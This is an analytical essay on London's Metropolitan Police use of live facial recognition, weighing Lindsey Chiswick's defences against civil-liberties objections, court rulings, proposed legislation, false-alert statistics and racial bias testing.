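# Civil-liberties objections to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition and Lindsey Chiswick's replies

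## How the Met uses live facial recognition, and who defends and opposes it

Live facial recognition (LFR) uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with pictures of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, began using it in 2016 and moved from trials to regular operations in January 2020. The Met values it as a way to find wanted and missing people in a crowd. Civil-liberties groups object that the cameras measure the face of everyone who passes, that the system sometimes picks out the wrong person, and that the police work largely under rules they wrote themselves, because Parliament has passed no law specifically on LFR. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met official responsible for LFR since 2019, has defended it before two parliamentary committees and in the High Court. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld the Met's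 policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, but stressed that they were ruling on its legality, not the merits of LFR.

### One deployment, step by step

In the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Chiswick describes an operation in Croydon, south London, on the evening of 7 December 2023. The Met started with an "intelligence case", its term for the reason to deploy in a particular place. Chiswick said Croydon had that year's highest murder rate and the most knife offences. Staff then compiled a watchlist, the set of images of people the police are looking for that is loaded into the system for a deployment. They selected people by category of crime, such as violence and outstanding court warrants, rather than by name. An officer of at least superintendent rank had to approve the list. Met watchlists at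 the time held around 8,000 or 9,000 images.

The Met mounts the cameras on a van that carries the computers, and puts up signs to warn people before they come into view. The software has already turned each watchlist picture into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. It does the same for every face that enters the "zone of recognition", the area where the camera can get a reliable image. According to Holgate and Farbey, the software then compares the new template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score. If the score passes a preset similarity threshold, the system issues an alert.

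A lower threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts, that is, alerts on somebody else. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, the measurement institute that tested the Met's algorithm, explained this trade-off to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Chiswick told the same committee that the Met checks the system during a deployment by having its own staff, whose pictures are on a separate list, walk past about every 40 minutes.

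An alert goes to an officer in the van, who has a large screen, and to officers on the pavement, who carry a device like a smartphone. They all see the face from the camera, the watchlist picture and the similarity score. If officers compare the faces and think they match, they approach the person, talk and ask for identification, which the Met calls an engagement. Otherwise, they need not act. An alert alone does not justify an arrest. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the officer must first form reasonable grounds. The Croydon operation ended in seven arrests, including one of a person wanted on suspicion of rape and burglary and another of a person who had failed to appear over a road traffic offence.

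If a passer-by does not trigger an alert, the software deletes their template at once and blurs their face on screen so that officers in the van cannot see it. Chiswick told MPs that the Met can keep a match for 31 days, or longer if the courts need it. The policy that the Met adopted on 11 September 2024 (the 2024 policy) requires staff to delete the video within 31 days, with some exceptions, and the watchlist within 24 hours. The Met can therefore keep blurred footage of an ordinary passer-by for weeks after the template is deleted, which Chiswick's summary to MPs, "We do not collect data", leaves out.

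In 2023 Chiswick could also say that the system connected the van only to its own cameras, not to the rest of London's CCTV. The Met no longer needs a van for every deployment. It ran a pilot with static cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* set out plans to extend their use to the West End.

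### Live, retrospective and operator-initiated use

The police use facial recognition in two other ways, and arguments about one use often do not apply to another. Retrospective facial recognition compares a picture taken earlier, such as a CCTV still or a frame from a doorbell camera, with stored police images. Police forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month, according to *Who governs police AI?* (Storer, 2026). The Met used to search through the national police database but now has its own system, which it says searches part of its collection of custody photographs.

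Operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs one person with a phone and searches police images on the spot, lies between the two. Chiswick called it "officer-initiated" in 2023, when the Met was not yet using it. The force has since started a six-month trial, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) said involves 100 officers. The Mayor of London argues that the technology lets officers check the identity of someone they have stopped without arresting that person and going to a police station, Computer Weekly reported. Big Brother Watch replied that people do not generally have to identify themselves to the police, and that a phone camera takes that freedom away. It also found that black and Asian people made up almost a quarter of those South Wales officers scanned with operator-initiated facial recognition, compared with 7% of the population.

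That worry is about whom an officer chooses to scan, whereas LFR cameras scan everyone in view. Storer describes the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, after software matched his face to CCTV footage. The case is a good reason to distrust officers who rely on a match, but because it involved a retrospective search by Thames Valley Police, it does not show how often the Met's live cameras misidentify people.

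### Lindsey Chiswick and her defence

Chiswick became the Met's director of intelligence in September 2018 and took over LFR from a deputy assistant commissioner in November 2019, two months before regular operations began. She has been director of performance and insight since November 2024. She also leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the heads of Britain's forces, and in that role runs a board that advises other forces on the technology. In July 2025 the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* still called her director of intelligence. Holgate and Farbey gave the newer title in April 2026, and a month later Storer described her as the Met's lead for facial recognition.

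Chiswick told the Commons committee on 24 May 2023 that LFR was a "precision-based" tool for finding a needle in a haystack, and would never produce huge numbers of arrests. The year's six deployments up to then had produced four alerts, all correct, and two arrests. Speaking to the Lords committee on 12 December, she compared it with an ordinary morning briefing, at which an officer might see photographs of 100 wanted people and could not hope to remember them. By July 2025 her emphasis had shifted, and she was citing more than 1,000 arrests since January 2024 and saying it "would be madness" for police not to keep up with the technology. Both arguments concern the people the system picks out, but her critics mostly object to its scanning everyone else, which it can do however precise it is.

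Chiswick replied that the scan is brief. She told the Lords committee that she was content for a camera to scan her own face briefly if the image was destroyed at once. She also cited surveys in which 60% to 80% of the public supported police use of the technology, but added that support is lower in some communities.

Chiswick also insisted that a person, not the software, makes the decision. The system suggests a possible match, and officers then use their ordinary powers and judgement. They are trained before every deployment. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham who gave evidence beside her, did not doubt the police's good intentions, but thought that an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, so an officer who stops someone depends on that person's voluntary co-operation. Paul Roberts of NEC, which supplies the software, said officers only have time to compare the faces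 by eye before the passer-by disappears into the crowd. The committee's chair, Baroness Hamwee, remarked that "human in the loop" had become "a bit of a mantra". Officers do check each alert, but only by looking quickly at two pictures, and the value of that check depends on what they do when they are unsure. The best-known test of this was the stop of Shaun Thompson in February 2024, after a false alert.

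Finally, Chiswick defended the Met by saying that it had published its policy, its legal mandate and the results of each deployment online. She said she wanted a single oversight body "with teeth" in place of many overlapping ones. When Baroness Chakrabarti pressed her, she agreed that no legislation specifically authorises LFR. In March 2024 the Met decided to review its policy in light of operational experience. After a legal challenge began that May, it accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and could seem more permissive than it intended. The 2024 policy replaced them.

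### The critics and what they want

Big Brother Watch campaigns against state surveillance. Its director, Silkie Carlo, has followed the Met's use of LFR from the start and often goes to watch deployments. In an October 2025 statement, the group called LFR a "mass surveillance tool" (Big Brother Watch, 2025). In a November 2026 statement, it demanded that police halt new deployments at least until Parliament has passed a law on "if, and how" they may use facial recognition. The "if" leaves room for Parliament to ban the technology altogether.

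In June 2026, the human-rights organisation Liberty asked for a pause. Its director, Akiko Hart, said the Met should stop using LFR until there is a legal framework with clear rules on how police use it (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). Liberty (2026) agreed with the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, that there should be strong legislation with rigorous oversight, but asked why the force was expanding LFR before such legislation existed. The government has promised provisions on facial recognition in a Police Reform Bill. Much of this dispute is therefore about what should happen in the meantime.

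Other critics would let LFR continue under tighter rules. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, told Storer that misidentifications are bound to happen and that police need very clear protocols for dealing with them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that oversees equality and human-rights law, intervened in the High Court case with written submissions and evidence from the official who leads its work on police LFR. Thompson and Carlo, who brought that case together, asked for much less than Carlo's organisation asks for in public. They accepted that the Met has the power to use LFR and did not argue that LFR is unlawful in principle, but they argued that the 2024 policy left officers too much discretion.

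### The Bridges case

The claimants framed their case so narrowly because of Edward Bridges's earlier challenge to the use of LFR by South Wales Police. In 2019 the High Court held in his case that LFR interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Police who merely photograph someone in public do not interfere with that right, but LFR extracts biometric data that identify a person uniquely, which is an interference even if the data are discarded a moment later. Chiswick's point about the fleeting scan is therefore relevant only to how serious the interference is.

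The court next found that the police's power to use LFR came from the common law, under which officers have a duty to prevent and detect crime and may make reasonable use of people's images to do so. They need a statute for physically intrusive methods such as taking fingerprints, but the court did not count LFR among these. Nobody disputed that analysis on appeal.

Besides a legal power, human-rights law requires "quality of law", meaning that the rules allowing an interference must be accessible and foreseeable, and must protect people against arbitrary decisions. The High Court thought that data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and South Wales Police's own policies together met this standard, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020. The force had not made clear who could go on a watchlist, and one of its categories, "other persons where intelligence is required",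 was too subjective. None of its documents contained criteria for where officers could use the cameras.

Chiswick told peers that both Bridges judgments had found the common law sufficient. This is right about the power to use LFR, but she left out the point on which South Wales Police lost. She had given MPs a fuller account in May, saying the Met had learned from the case that it must be able to justify whom it looks for and where.

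Bridges's lawyers had argued that police should use LFR only where they reasonably suspect that a sought person may be present, and should restrict watchlists to serious criminals at large. Neither court thought the law required these limits. The Court of Appeal also rejected his argument that the scan was disproportionate. In the judges' view, the effect on him was negligible because he was not on the watchlist and no officer had stopped him, and the scanning of many other people did not give that effect more weight.

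## The objection to scanning everyone who passes

Campaigners object most to the scanning itself, although the Court of Appeal thought it had a negligible effect on Edward Bridges. They argue that the cameras take a biometric from everyone who passes, almost none of whom the police suspect of anything. They also say that few people can realistically avoid the cameras, that some will stay away from a lawful protest rather than walk past them, and that Parliament has never authorised the scanning. Chiswick answers each point, though some of her answers are much better than others.

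### A check on people nobody suspects

Thompson and Carlo told the High Court that the police can take a face template without the person's consent or knowledge. Holgate and Farbey record figures from a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, who analysed the Met's 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025. The cameras scanned 1,707,194 faces, or about 13,000 per deployment. The average watchlist had 15,537 people on it, and the Met identified about 0.06% of them, or roughly nine people, per deployment. LFR therefore mostly scans people the police are not looking for.

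Critics say scanning everyone who passes undermines the presumption of innocence. Jasleen Chaggar, a legal and policy officer at Big Brother Watch, warned of "a nation of suspects" in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Chiswick replied in the same article, as she had in 2023, that the scan is fleeting and the software then destroys the template.

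Deleting the template of everyone who does not match is a good answer to people who fear a database, because the police cannot later use those templates to work out who walked down a street. The Court of Appeal called automatic deletion "crucial" in the Bridges case. But deletion does not help people who object to being checked at all, because the software checks them before it deletes anything. A constable who stopped everyone entering a street, looked up their names on a list and handed back their papers would keep no record either, and many people would still object. Karen Yeung told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the analogy of "I only saw you naked very briefly" does not work for surveillance on this scale.

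The comparison with identity papers goes too far in one respect, because LFR does not identify ordinary passers-by to the police. It shows only that the software found nobody similar enough on the watchlist. In June, Big Brother Watch (2026) called the cameras a "digital police line-up", which is more accurate than its other phrase, "walking ID cards".

The public also has to rely on the Met's assurance that the deletion takes place. Graham Stringer, an MP on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Chiswick whether any outside body checked her statements about blurring and deletion. She offered to show the system to anyone and listed the bodies that oversee the Met. When he pressed her, she cited the National Physical Laboratory's tests. But by her own description, the Met had commissioned those tests to measure accuracy and bias, not to check whether the system deletes what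 it should.

### Signs, turning back and covered faces

Chiswick also argues that people have a choice. "We do not force people to walk through the cameras," she told MPs, adding that she had seen many people turn round and that this was "absolutely fine". The Met puts up signs and announces some deployments on social media.

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP on the committee, objected that the camera has already photographed people's faces by the time they reach the sign. Chiswick said that people reach the signs before they enter the camera's view, which is quite short. The 2024 policy requires signs, or an equivalent such as loudspeaker announcements, outside the zone of recognition. That zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, so a person reading a sign might already be on film, though not yet close enough for a reliable match. The policy also requires staff to announce deployments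 in advance, except in urgent cases or where an announcement would compromise specific intelligence.

Even a well-placed sign only helps people who notice it, understand it and can take another route. Carlo told the High Court that the Met had used LFR in many of the places she visits for work, shopping and social events, including Westminster, Oxford Circus and Clapham Junction. In a later statement she complained that the signs were inadequate and that social media posts did not make clear where the cameras would be. The judges did not rule on these complaints because the case was about the Met's policy itself, not how the Met applied it.

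People who cannot take another route might cover their faces. Butler said that when Big Brother Watch held up a sign warning of LFR, the police fined one person £90 for covering their face to avoid the cameras, because they assumed the person had something to hide. "We police by consent in this country," she said, and anyone should be free to refuse to have the police take an image of their face. Chiswick agreed that the police work by consent, then talked about signs. Her only response about the fine was that if officers on the ground make an informed choice to stop somebody, "that is a policing decision".

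Carlo described a similar incident at a deployment near London Bridge in February 2024, where she said she saw an officer try to stop a passer-by whose face was covered. When she asked why, she said, he acknowledged that people may legally cover their faces, but called it "suspicious activity" that entitled him to try to stop and question the person. She said she had seen such stops several times, and that Chiswick's statement had dismissed her fear that masked demonstrators could face identity checks. Holgate and Farbey ruled Carlo's statement inadmissible, again because it concerned practice rather than the legality of the policy, so no court has tested her account.

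Both stories come from opponents of LFR, and they do not show how often officers stop people for covering their faces. Still, Chiswick gave MPs no assurance that officers would leave such people alone. If officers treat avoidance as a reason for suspicion, the choice she described is worth much less, because someone who avoids the camera may be checked by an officer instead.

### Protest

The Met deployed three LFR vans at the King's coronation in May 2023. Chiswick told MPs that the watchlist of just over 10,000 people was specific to the event and included "fixated individuals" who the police knew would attend and might do harm. The system produced two alerts, both correct. She said deterrence was another benefit, and that the Met had publicised its plans widely for that reason.

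Carlo was active in a republican group that had organised a demonstration that day. She told the High Court that she decided against attending once the Met announced it would use LFR. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival because she fears the cameras. The Met did not dispute that she counted as a victim for the purposes of her human-rights claim. Carlo is a committed campaigner, so her decision doesn't show how many less committed people stayed away. But it does show a problem with counting deterrence as a benefit, because announcing LFR can deter lawful protesters as well as people who mean harm.

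The Met warns in its 2024 policy that using LFR at a protest may deter people from exercising their rights, and tells authorising officers to take that into account, including when a march is due to pass through a crime hotspot where LFR is in use. The Equality and Human Rights Commission thinks the police need a stronger justification for using LFR at protests than elsewhere. In 2023 Mark Travis, then temporary deputy chief constable of South Wales Police, told peers that his force had not used LFR for protests and did not intend to do so routinely, because there were "far better technologies" for gathering intelligence about them.

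In May 2026 the Met used LFR at a protest for the first time, at an anti-immigration march in central London. It told Reuters that it had intelligence of a possible threat to public safety from someone attending, and that it had placed the cameras at approach points to the march, not on the route. The intelligence gives the Met a more specific reason than general crime-fighting. The position of the cameras is less reassuring, because people have to approach a march to join it. The protest's organisers and civil-liberties groups criticised the deployment. Big Brother Watch, whose director had earlier stayed away from a republican demonstration, defended the marchers' rights, saying that biometric identity checks could not become a condition of free speech.

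### The missing statute

On 12 December 2023 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of Liberty, asked Chiswick what "democratic and legal justification" the police had for using such intrusive technology. She noted that the EU had agreed a few days earlier to ban police from using real-time biometric identification in most circumstances without a judge's authorisation. At the Met, a superintendent can authorise a deployment. Chakrabarti also referred to the Met's own diagram of its legal mandate, which listed the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act, and pointed out that these Acts constrain police powers rather than create them.

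Chiswick replied that the primary source was the common law, with a "complex patchwork" of other laws beneath it and national guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police. Chakrabarti asked her to confirm that there was no specific legislation, and she did, pointing to the Bridges case. But Chakrabarti's question was partly about democracy, and a court ruling that the police can act without Parliament's approval does not give them that approval.

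The committee sided with the critics in a letter from its chair to the home secretary, James Cleverly (Hamwee, 2024, *Letter dated 26 January 2024 from Baroness Hamwee*). Computer Weekly reported that the peers found no clear legal basis for LFR and no rigorous standards or systems of regulation. According to the Morning Star, they also found no consistency in how forces trained their officers, and were "deeply concerned" that the police were expanding its use without proper scrutiny. Computer Weekly's *Government dismisses Lords' concerns over facial recognition* reports that the government of the day rejected these conclusions, saying there was already a "comprehensive legal framework".

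The present government has taken a different view. It consulted on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and published its response on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system" in need of clear and consistent laws, which is close to Chiswick's description three years earlier. The government plans a statute with specific powers and duties, a legally binding code of practice and an independent watchdog. The watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. This would largely meet Chiswick's request for a single body "with teeth".

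The biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner supported the plan but wanted more detail on oversight, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In June, Big Brother Watch expected legislation in the autumn. By the start of December 2026, the government had set out its proposals, but Parliament had not passed a law.

A law along these lines would meet the complaint that Parliament has never authorised LFR, but it would probably not satisfy people who object to the scanning itself, because the cameras would still scan everyone who passed. The Home Office says that police would have to use facial recognition proportionately, led by intelligence, and only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". That condition may be easy to meet in a city where, as Chiswick told peers, there are "a lot of wanted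 people".

### What Londoners tell pollsters

While there is no statute, the Met relies heavily on public opinion as evidence of consent. Chiswick gave her 2023 figure of 60% to 80% support when Baroness Hamwee asked whether the scale of an operation affected its proportionality. In May 2026 she told Reuters that "broadly, 80% of the public in quarterly surveys" supported the Met's use of LFR in London. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, also cites 80%, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* says the public is "firmly on our side".

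*'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports a 2026 Opinium poll of Londoners commissioned by Face Int, a company that sells facial verification. In the poll, 70% supported some police use of facial recognition, but more than half said police should use it only where there is a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, and 72% wanted the public to have a say in how it is used. Two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, 62% were concerned about how images of faces would be stored, and half saw a risk of racial bias.

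Jaffer gives the answers but not the exact questions, and Chiswick also quoted her 80% without the question. People may well answer a question about catching rapists differently from one about scanning everyone on a shopping street. "Some use" of "facial recognition" could also cover a retrospective search of CCTV, which a person might accept while opposing live cameras. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, though both suggest that most Londoners do not want a ban. Chaggar told Jaffer that the "vast majority" oppose being treated as guinea pigs by the police, which overstates the opposition in a poll where 70% backed some use.

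Support is also uneven, as Chiswick has acknowledged. Baroness Sanderson told her that she lived in Brixton, where stop and search had already scarred the community. Chiswick said local meetings often began with "reticence and negativity", but that people became supportive once the Met had explained what it does and does not do. That is her impression of people who came to a meeting, and few of those who walk past the Met's cameras will attend one. A majority in a poll cannot consent on behalf of someone who objects to being scanned, but it can show that a policy has democratic support, which is a reason for Parliament to vote on it.

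### From a few vans to lampposts and phones

These disputes matter more as the Met scans more people. Yeung told peers that the Met had scanned 144,000 faces in 2022 and made eight arrests, none for serious crimes. In the year covered by its 2025 report, the Met scanned more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. It made 962 arrests in that year, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The figures for the Croydon pilot of static cameras come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

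| Period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 144,000 | 8 | 18,000 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | over 3,100 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | over 2,700 |

Because the software deletes the templates, these figures must count faces, not different people, so someone who passes every day is counted many times. The Met now scans over 20 times as many faces a year as in 2022 and makes far more arrests per face scanned. The higher arrest rate helps its case that LFR is useful, but does little for the people who are scanned and not wanted, whose number has grown almost as fast as the total.

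The Met also reported that during the pilot, crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. This comparison cannot show that the cameras caused the falls. The British Transport Police, which is testing LFR at London stations, told Jaffer that crime had also fallen there during its operations, although no alert had led to a confirmed match. It attributed the fall to wider policing and the presence of more officers.

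In 2023 Chiswick had described a much more limited system, with cameras linked only to their own van. She thought searching for faces through cameras across the capital was probably technically possible, but said the law required a solid reason for each use. Yeung warned peers that the police could move from "line fishing to deep ocean trawling", a phrase she credited to a former biometrics commissioner. Chiswick called this a "dystopian, quite frightening future" but said it was not about to happen, because existing cameras hang too high to capture faces well and an officer has to be nearby to respond to a match. "It simply does not work as a set-up," she said. Lord Filkin, who had raised the question, found that "very optimistic". Travis told the same hearing that moving from vans to cameras mounted on infrastructure would be "a big step" and would need clear direction.

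The Met took that step in Croydon less than two years later. It temporarily fixes dedicated cameras to lampposts and similar structures, and staff monitor them remotely while officers wait on the ground. This avoids both obstacles Chiswick had mentioned without turning London's existing CCTV into one network, so what she told peers about the old cameras was not wrong. But the obstacles were practical, so the Met could avoid them by itself, and it did so before Parliament had passed any law on the subject.

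The Met plans to have dozens of static cameras in the West End, including Soho, by the end of 2026. Foot reported that they will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day, more than were scanned in the whole of 2022. The Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, also appeared to confirm in July that the police would use LFR on Oxford Street, according to Jaffer. Telling people to take another route is harder when the cameras cover a city's main theatre and shopping districts. "To see a play, you must now pay with your privacy," Jack Coulson of Big Brother Watch said of the plan.

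A trial of operator-initiated facial recognition began in November 2026. Officers taking part can use a phone to photograph a suspect without consent and compare the picture with a million custody images, according to a report by The Independent summarised in Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). The phones do not scan crowds, but the person being photographed cannot read a sign and turn back, which Chiswick said people could do when they saw her vans.

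## False matches, the stop of Shaun Thompson and racial bias

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols the streets to steer young people away from gangs. The system matched him to a watchlist picture of his brother, and police stopped him. According to Holgate and Farbey, a court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after he was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

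Officers doubted that Thompson was the man in the picture, but they questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They ended the stop after checking police records on his brother and seeing a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone. SW Londoner, a local news site, reported that officers held him for 30 minutes although he showed several identity documents. He called LFR "stop and search on steroids".

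### What the officers decided

Chiswick's main assurance about false alerts is that an officer, not the software, decides what to do. The officers who stopped Thompson did have that choice, since nothing in the system compelled them to question him. But although they doubted the match, the alert still left him having to prove that he was somebody else.

Ten weeks earlier, Baroness Sanderson had asked Chiswick what happens when the police stop the wrong person. Chiswick told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that officers find out "through identification measures, whether a fingerprint or another check", and then let the person go. Asking Thompson for fingerprints was in line with that practice, but Chiswick did not say what happens if the person refuses.

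Dawn Butler had raised a similar case with Chiswick at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2023. Butler said that the Met stopped someone near Oxford Circus in January 2022 after a false alert. The person showed identification, she said, but officers carried out further checks, including biometric tests, before letting them go. Chiswick did not have the details with her and offered to provide them later. The case rests on Butler's account. If her account is correct, Thompson was not the first person officers continued to check after being shown identification.

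The Met's 2024 policy, adopted after Thompson's stop, says that an alert must not automatically lead to an engagement, but that the "general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person once they have compared the images. Officers should normally make further enquiries before they arrest, search or detain anyone, except with a "non-compliant subject" when the officer honestly believes that an arrest or detention cannot wait. An officer convinced by a match might apply this exception to someone who refuses fingerprints, but it should not apply to someone in Thompson's position, because the officers who stopped him had doubts.

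### Where the 81% comes from

Butler also asked Chiswick whether 81% of the people LFR flagged were innocent. Chiswick said she did not recognise the figure, though she knew it kept "popping up". The figure matches the results of a University of Essex study of the Met's own trials, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Fussey and Murray observed the last six of the ten trials, starting in June 2018, from the control rooms and on the street.

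They analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight. The 81% is the share of all 42 alerts that were not confirmed as correct, so it includes the 16 that officers rejected and the four people they lost, some of whom may have been on the watchlist. Among the people officers stopped, the error rate was 64%.

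Butler's figure therefore had a sound source, but it was about four years old, and the Met had since updated the software. The figure did not show that the system was "81% incorrect" in 2023, as she put it. Chiswick was also too quick to distance the Met from such results. When Baroness Henig said she had read that more than half the people picked out at a London shopping centre were misidentified, Chiswick suggested that another company's software might be responsible. Henig did not name the exercise, but the Met's own trials had included the Westfield centre in Stratford.

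The Met saw a draft of the Essex report and chose not to use its right of reply. After publication it attacked the findings, as the journalist Tony Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

The study is also the best evidence on how well officers check alerts. Their judgement prevented as many as 16 mistaken stops, but when they thought a match was credible, they were wrong more often than right. Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", which would help to explain this.

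### Two ways to count the same mistake

The Met usually divides the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned, while its critics divide by the number of alerts. Holgate and Farbey give both rates for 2024 before the new policy took effect on 11 September. The system produced one false alert per 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false.

If 2.1% of alerts are false, the system produced about 48 alerts for every 33,435 faces, of which 47 were right and one was wrong. That one mistake is 0.003% of the faces but 2.1% of the alerts, a rate 700 times higher. People who are not on the watchlist can use the lower rate to estimate how likely they are to trigger an alert as they pass, while officers can use the higher one to judge how much to trust an alert.

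The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If only one had passed instead of 47, half of the software's alerts would have been false. This helps to explain the poor results of the early trials. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) puts the false alert rate of earlier versions of the software at about one in 1,000 faces. At that rate, a crowd of 10,000 produces about ten false alerts, so most alerts will be false if the system correctly recognises fewer than ten people on the watchlist.

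The Met's record has since improved greatly by both measures. The force used a similarity threshold of 0.60 from January 2020, including on the day it stopped Thompson, and raised the threshold in two steps in July 2024.

| Period | Threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60, then 0.62 from 11 July and 0.64 from 25 July | 2.1% of alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None in 453 alerts |
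| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 |

SW Londoner calculated from deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 12 false alerts in 2025 do not necessarily mean that the system got worse after a run of 453 alerts without a mistake, because a system with a long-run error rate of up to about 0.7% could plausibly produce such a run. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or roughly one per 300,000 faces.

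Raising the threshold can only reduce the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises as they walk past. That share was 89% when Mansfield tested the system at 0.60. The Metropolitan Police describes 0.64 as its typical setting and 0.60 as its minimum, so it could still return to 0.60.

After the High Court ruling in April 2026, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that none of the previous year's 12 false alerts had led to an arrest. Critics of police facial recognition cite the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury, but that does not contradict Rowley because it followed a retrospective search rather than a live alert. However, arrest figures leave out much of what people object to, including the stop of Thompson, whom the police did not arrest.

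The length of the stop is a better measure of the harm, and the Met's account of it is more reassuring. It says that officers did not stop four of the ten people misidentified in its 2025 report and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. That is far shorter than Thompson's half-hour, though the figures are the Met's own. Officers still spoke to most of those misidentified, which may be hard to avoid at a high threshold because the remaining false alerts are likely to involve people who really do look alike, as brothers often do.

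### Testing the software for racial bias

Live facial recognition can lead to unequal treatment even if its overall error rate is low. The software may make more mistakes with Black people's faces, the watchlists may contain a disproportionate number of Black people, or the Met may put its cameras more often in areas where many Black people live. Any of these could happen without the others, and the Met's strongest evidence is about the software.

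That evidence comes from the test Mansfield ran at the National Physical Laboratory with Home Office funding. In July and August 2022, his team sent volunteers who were not on the police watchlists through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The team later ran video of the crowds through the Met's software, comparing it with pictures of the volunteers and 178,000 other faces. It chose equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces because the make-up of a watchlist can skew the results. It then scaled the results down to the size of real watchlists.

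At a threshold of 0.60, the system generated a false alert for about one in 6,000 people when the watchlist had 10,000 entries, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. A longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it. The system was best at recognising Asian women on the watchlist and worst with Black women, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significantly worse at recognising people under 20, partly because taller people hid them from the camera.

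The racial balance of false alerts depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | False alerts against the 178,000 faces |
|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None |
| 0.62 | One volunteer |
| 0.60 | Seven volunteers, with no significant racial imbalance |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More volunteers, with a significant imbalance against Black people |

Marion Oswald, a law academic at the Alan Turing Institute, told MPs that at a threshold of 0.56 the software falsely identified 33 people, 22 of them Black. Mansfield recommended at least 0.60 where possible, and told the committee he believed the Met did not use the settings at which the bias appeared.

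Both sides have simplified this result. Chiswick told the High Court that the test found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, which is true at the settings the Met uses but not at lower ones. Big Brother Watch (2023) said the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases", though it acknowledged that the police could mitigate them with the right settings. The group was right about race at low thresholds, but Mansfield's key findings do not include a significant difference by sex.

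The finding at 0.60 is also weaker than it sounds, because seven people are too few to reveal anything but a very large imbalance. Mansfield told MPs, "You could never show that there is no bias". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, called the test a snapshot of one version of one system at one setting, and said its results might not hold in poor lighting or with worse watchlist pictures. The test is good evidence that the threshold matters and that the Met has chosen a sensible one, but it cannot guarantee equal results on the street.

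### Eight of ten false alerts

The Met's 2025 report showed that eight of the ten people the system had wrongly picked out on the street were Black. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the 80% share "disturbing". According to BBC News, the Met wrote in the report that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

With only ten false alerts, the long-run share involving Black people could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A sample this small can still be informative if the share of Black people in it differs enough from their share of everyone who passed the cameras, but the system does not keep the faces needed to make that comparison.

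If 30% of the people scanned were Black and false alerts occurred at random, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 600 times, which would be hard to attribute to chance. If half were Black, this would happen about once in 18 times, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. On this simple calculation, the Met's reply works only if about half or more of the people it scanned were Black. The Met may have used a different test, but it needs to say what it compared the eight false alerts with.

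The calculation also shows how the Met and its critics can both be partly right. If 30% of the three million faces belonged to Black people, about one in 110,000 of them triggered a false alert, compared with about one in a million other faces. The risk would be tiny for everyone but about nine times as high for Black people.

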